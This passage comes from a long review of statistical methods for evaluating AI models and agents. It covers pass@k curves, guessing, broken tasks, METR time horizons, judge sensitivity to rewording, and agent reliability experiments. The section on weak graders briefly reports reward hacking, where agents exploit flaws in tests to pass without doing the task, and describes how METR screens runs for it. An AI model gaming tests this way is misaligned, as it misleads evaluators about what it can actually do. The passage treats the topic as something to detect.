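From ten runs on, each tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points, because the agent becomes likely to solve roughly one more of the four tasks. Someone who knew only the 2.8% average and assumed all four tasks were equally hard would predict 94% after 100 runs. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns of the same mistake in security testing, where using the average difficulty overstates how many problems repeated tests will find.

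Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data, including Brown and colleagues' results for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average followed a power law. Once most tasks have been solved, the share still unsolved after k runs is roughly proportional to k^(−b), where b depends on how many tasks have success probabilities close to zero. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many runs if b is 1 and about ten times as many if b is 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that n runs cannot measure a success probability below about 1/n on any one task, so they fit a distribution to all the tasks together. This estimates how many tasks have very low success probabilities but doesn't identify which of them are impossible.

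Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that pass@k levels off only when the remaining tasks have a success probability of exactly zero. In their reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved all but two of the 128 MATH problems (98%) within 10,000 attempts. The success probability on each of those two is probably below 0.03%, by the 3/n rule, but the data can't show whether it is zero.

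Extra attempts stop helping much sooner when nobody can recognise a correct answer than when someone can. Bay and Yearick studied 256 attempts by the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, and on almost as many after just 64 attempts. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, extra attempts only made a wrong answer more certain to be the most common.

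The same data support treating the success probability as fixed. The 256 attempts were repeated in five sessions, and each problem's success rate varied between sessions by hardly more than chance would predict.

### Lucky guesses and weak graders

When a model gets thousands of attempts, some of its successes are luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The original Qwen model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

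*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit the effect of guessing. Whether that is low enough depends on the task. With 30 possible answers, random guessing gives a pass@32 of 66%, but it is unlikely to produce a working 50-line program in any realistic number of attempts. Requiring a minimum success probability, as Cover@τ does, is a better safeguard if the minimum is well above the guessing rate.

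Guessing also inflates the score on a single attempt. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) makes the simplifying assumption that a model can solve a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, accuracy is K + (1 − K)c. A model that scores 70% on questions with four options would then be able to solve 60% of them, and one in seven of its correct answers would be a lucky guess. Repeating the questions can expose the guesses, but only if the model makes a new guess each time. If it always guesses option B, it will appear able to solve the questions where B is correct.

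Weak graders have a similar effect. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, an agent that never writes a correct program still has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs. Agents can also exploit flaws in the tests to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes how METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores. When an agent succeeds only once or twice in thousands of runs, reading the trajectories of those successes takes little time and is the best way to find out whether they are real.

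### Broken tasks

A wrong reference answer can make a task look clearly beyond a model's ability. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, because one of the reference answers was wrong. A weaker model could do better on such a problem, since its errors are more varied and more likely to include the incorrect reference answer.

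Even a few broken tasks make very high reliability impossible to measure. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a perfect agent will score 98%, so no agent can demonstrate a 99% success rate.

Before blaming a failure on a capability limit, an evaluator should confirm that a known correct solution passes the grader and that a person can solve the task from the instructions given to the agent. If several strong models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the reference answer is worth checking too.

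### Searching for hidden ability

Evaluators call the search for wordings, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do "elicitation". METR does this on a small set of development tasks, where its staff choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set and check whether it had enough tokens to finish. The separation matters because anyone who tries enough settings on the same tasks will eventually find one that scores well by luck.

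Elicitation for a single task has to cover many combinations of scaffold and wording, which leaves few runs for each. Suppose an evaluator tries three scaffolds with ten wordings each, runs every combination ten times, and sees no success. The 300 failures suggest an average success probability below 1%. But each of the 30 combinations had only ten runs, so any one could still have a success probability of up to 26%.

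No number of failures can prove that a task is beyond an agent, because the next attempt might succeed, and one genuine success is enough to show that the agent can do it. A careful report would therefore describe what was tried, for example "no successes in 300 runs, using three scaffolds and ten wordings", instead of stating that the agent cannot do the task. The wordings should also be reasonable, since a prompt that contains the solution only tests whether the agent can copy it.

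### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time that people typically need for tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times human experts on most of its tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

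A two-hour horizon could mean that the agent reliably solves half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance on each of them. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlimited retries would therefore raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from around 50% to only about 67%. The split also implies that at most a third of the variance in its results came from chance within tasks, and the rest from differences between tasks of similar length. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because six runs are too few to sort tasks precisely. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will succeed on all six runs about a quarter of the time.

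Human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, because it solved none between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

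A time horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks people can hand over to an agent. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stresses that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The 3/n rule gives the same number, since an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Users can't simply rely on the 80% horizon that METR also publishes, either. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

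Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

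The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither figure measures how much of an agent's success at a given task length is due to chance. Chance matters more as tasks get longer, because retrying helps only if someone can check the result, and checking a week's work can take a long time.

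Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports results on open-ended tasks that have no automatic grader. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That could be a capability limit, but how strongly the result supports one depends on how many designs the staff reviewed and how many wordings of the request they tried.

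## Experiments that repeat and reword the same requests

An evaluator can compare the effect of rewording with a repeat baseline by sending each request twice in wording A and twice in wording B. The baseline is how often the model's answers to the same wording agree. If its answers to different wordings agree less often than that, the wording has an effect.

In the earlier four-task example, the results would look like this:

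| Task | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 87.5% | 62.5% | 25 |

Tasks B and C both give inconsistent results across wordings, but only C has a gap. The averages also give two of the three terms in the variance formula. The variance between runs is half of the 12.5-point shortfall from perfect repeat agreement, and the variance between the two wordings is a quarter of the average gap. Both equal 0.0625, as before.

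### Twenty-five judges, two wordings each

The 2026 revision of *JudgeSense* applies this design to language models that act as judges. It uses 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The instruction is reworded while the text to be graded stays the same. For example, the judge answers yes or no to whether a statement is "factually correct" in one wording and "accurate" in the other. All 25 judges ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept the setting.

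| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 3.4 |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The 25 judges provide weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would, because they come from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may also share a weakness. When *JudgeSense* allows for this, only the losses in agreement on coherence and correctness clearly exceed two points, the smallest loss it treats as meaningful.

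Coherence stands out partly because it is rated from 1 to 5. A change from 3 to 4 counts as an inconsistency, whereas a lower probability of "yes" doesn't count unless the answer itself changes. When *JudgeSense* merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the coherence gap fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, not far above the gap for correctness.

Like many measures of consistency, the gap does not measure whether a verdict is right. It is also a fair measure of consistency only if the wordings are equivalent. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included an instruction that asked whether a response contained errors. "Yes" meant the opposite of what it meant under the other instructions, so a judge that answered correctly under both wordings looked inconsistent. The apparent inconsistency was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test. The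 new version automatically checks that both instructions in a pair use the same answers in the same direction. But no independent person or model has confirmed that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgement, so differences in meaning may explain part of the gap.

### How noise hides wording sensitivity

The gap shrinks when a judge becomes noisier, even if its preferred verdict still depends on the wording. Suppose a judge says "yes" to an item with probability p under wording A and q under wording B. Averaged over the two wordings, the chance that two answers to the same wording agree is:

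½ [p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]

The chance that answers to different wordings agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

gap = (p − q)²

If the judge always says "yes" under A and "no" under B, the gap is 100 points. If noise makes it give the opposite verdict 30% of the time, p is 0.7, q is 0.3 and the gap is 16 points. With 40% noise, the gap is 4 points. The judge still says "yes" more often under A and "no" more often under B, but the test can barely detect the difference.

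Two judges from the coherence task show why this matters:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two set-ups) | 63.0% | 62.8% | 0.2 |

Both judges changed their rating on about a third or more of the reworded items. For Llama, the wording was responsible. DeepSeek changed its rating just as often when the wording stayed the same, so its near-zero gap does not mean its ratings are stable. The gap also does not rule out an effect of wording. Its 95% confidence interval extends to about 6 points, and because the gap is a squared difference, a gap of that size would result if rewording shifted 25 percentage points of probability from one rating to the next on every item.

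*JudgeSense* therefore draws no conclusions about a judge on a task where it gives the same answer to fewer than 90% of repeated identical requests. This rule excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. The rule dates from a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and the wording effect disappeared.

The rule affects the average gap because it selects judges by one of the two figures used to calculate that gap. Without it, the average gap would be 15.8 points instead of 18.1 for coherence and 3.9 instead of 3.4 for relevance, but the main conclusions would stay the same. Of the 87 remaining combinations, 36 had too few items to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they showed, so a small gap for a single judge can still be uninformative.

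Whether noise hides wording sensitivity depends on how the judge will be used. If it will always be used under the same noisy conditions, a small, precisely measured gap means that rewording makes little difference to the chance of each verdict, but it does not show how the judge would respond to rewording at a less noisy setting.

### The same judge inside an agent scaffold

*JudgeSense* also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in an agent scaffold, which sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let the user set the temperature. The gap shrank by 40% to 86% on the four tasks. Results for two of them show why:

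| Task | Set-up | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Direct requests | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 |
| | Scaffold | 91.0% | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| Coherence | Direct requests | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 |
| | Scaffold | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 |

In the scaffold, the judge looked less sensitive to wording because its agreement with itself on identical requests fell even more than its agreement across wordings. It had not become more dependable, since someone who reworded the coherence instruction would have got a different rating for 44% of the summaries, compared with 21% through direct requests.

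*JudgeSense* ruled out missing answers, unreadable answers and accidental changes to the repeated prompts. But it could not separate the effect of the unknown temperature from those of the batches or the rest of the scaffold. In the same scaffold, later versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus repeated their own answers on 97% and 99% of the correctness items, but on only 62% and 85% of the coherence items. The noise therefore seems to affect close judgements most. A wording effect measured through direct requests may not hold in a scaffold, even for the same model.

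### When a paraphrase is the baseline

To test whether a patient's gender affects a diagnosis, researchers change words such as "he" and "male" in the prompt and count how many answers change. Some answers would change after any edit, so studies of bias also need a comparison edit that leaves the patient's gender the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Compared to What?*, using 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the answer. They swapped the gendered words in one version of each question and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase a sentence in the other, changing about the same share of tokens.

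Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. Chance could easily explain the difference. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit does, because larger changes alter more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in the patient's description, and in 14% of cases when they altered 60%.

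Yang and colleagues then retested an earlier claim that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Each combination of edit, question and model is one possible effect, so there were 24, and measuring each in five ways gave 120 statistical tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger change than a paraphrase produced. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and they covered two of the 24 effects.

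A repeat baseline alone would have led to a different conclusion. With ten answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.7, 14 of the 24 effects were larger than sampling randomness could explain, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues caution that the two comparisons use different statistics and that the second is more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. With only 100 descriptions, the study could also have missed a real but modest effect of gender.

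The method can detect obvious effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's.

Counting changed answers can still miss a bias that always points the same way. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gendered words from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. However, gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because one answer was usually much more likely than the other. Paraphrases might push some answers towards "professor" and others towards "nurse", while a gender swap pushes them consistently in one direction. The two kinds of edit can therefore affect people very differently even if they change the same number of answers.

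### Estimates of how much wording contributes

Other studies divide the total variation into shares, and their estimates for wording range from almost nothing to nearly everything.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list creative uses for a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses from each model to each of ten prompts. An automated system scored the originality of each response from 1 to 5, and a program counted the ideas.

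| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt with the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

With 100 repeats, there is little risk of mistaking chance for an effect of the prompt. But most of the prompts were not equivalent. They included instructions to "be bold, be weird" and to avoid generic ideas, and a statement that the model was the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations (a rephrasing, a formatting change, a different order and added typos) produced originality scores similar to those from the basic prompt. The 36.4% therefore mostly measures the benefit of asking for originality in different ways, rather than sensitivity to wording.

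*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports almost the opposite result for safety ratings. Solomon Messing's framework, Total Evaluation Error, estimates how much each part of an evaluation adds to the uncertainty of its final score. He applied it to 141 responses that four models gave to potentially harmful requests. Three judges rated whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats.

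| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording, averaged over judges | Under 0.5% |
| Repeats | Under 0.5% |

No wording made the judges as a group much stricter or more lenient, but some wordings did so for individual judges. The exact shares depend on which judges are on the panel. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the three judge-related shares totaled between 68% and 83%, compared with 73% for the full panel.

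A third study found that wording affected models' ratings of robots far more than chance did. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models recordings of robots at work and an instruction such as "Rotate the wooden cube 90 degrees clockwise", and had them rate the robot's progress from 1 to 5. Developers can use such ratings to train robots, so a rating that depends on the phrasing would reward the wrong behaviour.

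Jeung and colleagues sent the same request ten times for each of 300 pairs of a recording and an instruction. Averaged over seven models, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.09 points between repeats and 0.52 points between paraphrases. Squaring these averages gives variances of about 0.008 and 0.27. The variance between paraphrases includes some chance variation, since the models rated each paraphrase only once in the main test. Subtracting the variance between repeats leaves roughly 97% of it due to wording.

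Nearly all the paraphrases probably meant the same as the original requests. Jeung and colleagues had three language models check each paraphrase and discarded it if any model flagged a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that human checkers had rejected.

Sensitivity to wording may also lead to worse choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, but Gemini gave 61% of recordings both a failing and a passing score when instructions switched between describing an action and describing its result, compared with 16% for Claude. When each model had to pick the best of 20 recordings, Gemini's choice was on average 1.33 points worse than the best available, and Claude's was 0.58 points worse. Across 11 models, those more sensitive to wording tended to make worse choices, though the models also differed in other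 ways.

### Why the shares disagree

The shares refer to different totals:

| Study | What the total includes | Wording or prompt share |
|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Single responses from 12 models | 36.4% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Single responses from 12 models | 4.2% |
| Messing, safety | The average score of a whole evaluation | Under 0.5%, or about 12% with effects on individual judges |
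| Jeung and colleagues | Scores from one model for one recording | About 97% |

The most important difference is whether a result describes a single answer or an average. Messing's average safety score combines at least 141 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 16,920 verdicts. Random differences between repeats mostly cancel out over them, but the effect of choosing a judge is averaged over only three judges. Suppose that, for a single verdict, judges had a variance of 1 and repeats had a variance of 10. Repeats would then contribute 10/16,920 to the variance of the average and judges would contribute 1/3, so the repeats' share would be about 0.2%.

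Averaging also removes much of the wording sensitivity that *JudgeSense* measures, because verdict changes in opposite directions cancel out. Messing's share of under 0.5% is therefore compatible with the gaps in *JudgeSense*.

The prompt's share of the variation also depends on the outcome measured. Haase and colleagues scored the same responses for originality and number of ideas, and the prompt's share was nearly nine times as large for originality. Most of their prompts asked for better ideas, and none asked for more. Their originality score is also an average over all the ideas in a response, sometimes more than a hundred, which probably reduces the variation between repeats.

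The choice of wordings can change a share of the variance even more. In another of Messing's tests, on MMLU, models' average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompts' share of the variance was 2.7%. A fifth prompt did not tell models to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses for being too long. Messing excluded this prompt because it did not ask for the same kind of answer. Including it and marking the incomplete responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

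Paraphrases that are further from the original wording tend to have larger effects, even when they mean the same thing. In the robot study, GPT-5.1 gave both failing and passing scores to 15% of recordings when only synonyms changed, 20% when the sentence structure changed, and 30% when the instruction switched between action and result. The three groups contained different recordings, which may explain part of the increase.

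Temperature changes how much of the variance in results comes from wording rather than chance. Suppose a judge's verdict is a single token, and the probability of "yes" is 60% under one wording and 40% under another. The variance is 0.01 between wordings and 0.24 between runs, so wording accounts for 4% of the total. At temperature zero, on a server with repeatable outputs, the verdict is always "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second, so wording accounts for 100%.

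A high temperature does not always make answers vary much, though. Several models in the robot study gave almost the same rating every time, even at a temperature of 1. They had to reply with only a score, so random choices had little chance to build up.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. For the models they ran themselves, they measured variation between repeats at temperature 1 and variation between prompts at temperature 0. The two spreads combined exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a model's values from one answer, but the different temperatures make it impossible to tell whether chance or wording is the bigger problem.

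In the study's tests of commercial models, GPT-4o ran at its default temperature throughout, so its variation between prompts already includes sampling randomness, and adding the variation between repeats counts that randomness twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at settings meant to be deterministic, and Nguyen and Ahmad note that the zero variation recorded between its repeats is only a lower bound. Some of the study's prompts also had a friendly or combative tone, which is a larger change than a paraphrase.

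Pooling several models lowers the share of variation attributed to wording, because differences between models add to the total. Someone who uses only one model doesn't face those differences. Without them, the prompt's share in the originality results of Haase and colleagues rises from 36% to 62%.

A prompt can also help one model more than another, which is called an interaction. For someone using a single model, this is part of the prompt's effect. Counting it raises the prompt's share of the variation to 82% for originality and 31% for the number of ideas. These are averages over the 12 models, and the share for any one of them could be quite different. The same choice explains the two figures for Messing's safety ratings. Wording's share is under 0.5% if only effects common to all judges count, and about 12% if effects on individual judges count too.

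### What can be compared

Within a study, comparing repeats with rewordings is fair if both use the same model, temperature, set-up and scoring. The robot study's 0.09 and 0.52 meet this condition, although they are averages over models with different settings. The gaps in *JudgeSense* can be used to compare judges on the same task, as long as each judge agrees with itself often enough and there are enough items. Comparing gaps between tasks requires more care when one task has five possible answers and another has two.

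Percentages from different studies are rarely directly comparable. For example, the figures of 36% and under 0.5% do not show that creative tasks are more than 70 times as sensitive to wording as safety ratings, because the first covers prompts that ask for different things and describes single responses, while the second covers similar instructions and describes an average. The Brittlebench estimate of up to half also concerns single answers, but it is an upper bound.

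If a study reports its variance components before any averaging, researchers can convert some of its results. They can choose which interactions to include and calculate the share of variance for a single answer or for an average over any number of items, wordings and repeats. This conversion cannot correct for differences in temperature or in the choice of wordings. It also cannot turn results about ratings and lists of ideas into estimates for agents, whose success depends on a long series of responses and actions.

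## Experiments that separate the sources in agents

An evaluator can find out which source makes an agent unreliable by changing one source, leaving the others unchanged and rerunning the same tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* with agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. They ran each of 361 OSWorld tasks three times under every condition. GPT-5, in the Agent S3 scaffold, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% all ten times.

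### Comparing the same tasks before and after

Because averages such as pass^1 and pass^3 can hide offsetting changes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compare conditions task by task, using two standard tests.

McNemar's test considers only whether the agent solved a task in all three runs. If b tasks gain that status after a change and c tasks lose it, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

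A statistic above 3.84 counts as significant, because chance alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. If 40 tasks gain and 20 lose, the statistic is 6.7. If 110 gain and 90 lose, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 2, since a difference of 20 could easily be luck when so many tasks move both ways. Some movement is inevitable, because even if an agent solves a task 90% of the time, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of two sets of three runs will be all successes.

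The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, from zero to three. It ranks the changes in this number by size and tests whether the increases outweigh the decreases. It can detect a change from one success to two on a task, which McNemar's test ignores.

### Switching off randomness

One intervention combined temperature zero with batch-invariant computation. Another added a fixed step-by-step plan, which the model wrote once from the instruction and the opening screenshot and then followed in every run. GPT-5 only accepts a temperature of 1, so these tests used three smaller open-weight models. The last column of the table is b − c, the net increase in the number of tasks solved in all three runs.

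| Model | Setting | pass^1 | pass^3 | Net change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Usual sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | |
| | Temperature zero | 29.3% | 16.6% | −20 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | −1 |
| OpenCUA | Usual sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | |
| | Temperature zero | 25.9% | 18.0% | +20 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | +23 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Usual sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | |
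| | Temperature zero | 29.0% | 20.5% | +19 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | +14 |

All the changes in the last column are significant except Qwen's −1. However, the figures for UI-TARS with a fixed plan are inconsistent, because a net gain of 14 tasks would have raised pass^3 by 3.9 points, not 1.7.

If the desktop had behaved identically every time, each task at temperature zero would have either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, and pass^1 would have equalled pass^3. The two scores still differed by 12.7 points for Qwen, 7.9 for OpenCUA and 8.5 for UI-TARS, compared with 10 to 11 points under the usual sampling. Much of the variation therefore remained without any randomness in the model. The most likely source is the environment, such as a window still loading when the agent takes a screenshot, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not trace the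 causes of individual differences.

Temperature zero also changed average success. Always taking the most likely token raised pass^1 by three to four points for OpenCUA and UI-TARS, which suggests that random draws had caused these models more mistakes than they had fixed. Qwen's pass^1 fell by about the same amount. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how the models choose tokens, and suggest that randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes in its environment. For example, an agent that always takes its most likely action might keep clicking a button that doesn't respond, while a random draw might lead it to try a menu. That could explain Qwen's drop, but the experiment did not test it. Qwen was also the only one of the three to run in Agent S3, so the scaffold may have contributed to the drop.

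The fixed plan made up for most of Qwen's loss and added little for OpenCUA. For UI-TARS, it cancelled much of the gain. A plan that the model writes before taking any action may be poor, and the agent then follows it in every run.

### Changing how the screen looks

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also measured environment noise directly. They prepared two desktops that differed from the standard one in cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone, and gave one of them a new wallpaper as well. They compared three runs on the standard desktop with a mixed set made up of the first of those runs and one run on each altered desktop.

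| Model | Standard desktop, pass^1 / pass^3 | Mixed desktops, pass^1 / pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 56.1% / 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 67.5% / 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |

Only Claude's decline is statistically significant. The design understates the effect, because one run in each mixed set used the standard desktop. If that run was typical, Claude's success rate on the altered desktops was about four points lower, not 2.7.

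The three runs on the standard desktop provide a baseline for variation between repeated runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe all the alterations as cosmetic. The time zone change is the least clearly cosmetic, because "tomorrow" can be a different date in Tokyo than in Los Angeles.

### Clearer instructions

The largest gains came from giving the agents more information. GPT-5 read the code of each task's grader and rewrote the instruction to include anything the grader checked that the original left out. The researchers then corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and 5 made it trivial, for instance by including the answer.

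Two further conditions let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one, it learned only that the attempt had failed. In the other, a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. Each cell of the table gives pass^1 and then pass^3:

| Model | Original | Clarified | Retry, told only of failure | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
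| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

GPT-5 gained more from a clear instruction than from five retries, which suggests that missing information was a larger problem for it than bad luck. The opposite was true for Kimi, which gained more from the retries. Clarification significantly raised Kimi's number of successes per task, but not the number of tasks it solved all three times.

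Some of the original requests were ambiguous, so the clarified instructions are not equivalent wordings, and these gains do not measure wording sensitivity. For example, a user who asks for Times New Roman as "the default font" may mean the default for one document or for every new one. GPT-5 reasonably chose the first, but the grader checked for the second.

In other cases the grader was wrong. One user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader accepts only a document with exactly three items. When the clarified instruction asked for three addresses instead, success rose from none of three runs to all three. The clarification changed the request to one that matched the grader, rather than making the user's original request clearer.

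Feedback after a failure can even name the exact setting and value that the grader checks for. A real user might not know these, or might not notice the failure at all. The last column of the table is therefore better read as what an agent could achieve with an unusually well-informed user.

### Plans from earlier runs

In the final tests, the agents kept the clarified instructions and also received advice based on their own earlier runs. A model compared the successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan, with a list of things to do and avoid. After three more runs, the model revised the plan.

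| Model | No plan, pass^1 / pass^3 | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% / 57.6% | 71.0% / 61.8% | 72.5% / 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% / 67.3% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 73.0% / 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% / 38.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

Kimi's first plan raised pass^3 by 5.3 points but pass^1 by only 1.2. More tasks were solved in every run, while the total number of successes changed little, as expected if the variance between runs fell.

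Claude did worse with the first plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude often works by writing code, and the system compares runs by what appears on the screen, where many effects of code don't show. The plans also relied on knowing which runs had really succeeded, which a company without an automatic grader would have to check.

The sizes of the effects in these experiments are not directly comparable, because the tests of randomness used three small models and the tests of instructions used three much stronger ones. The results therefore don't establish that ambiguity matters more than randomness.

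### Fifteen models, five repeats and five paraphrases

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared many more models on the same 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted every task five times with the original wording and also received five paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, either each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, or the tools returned data in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

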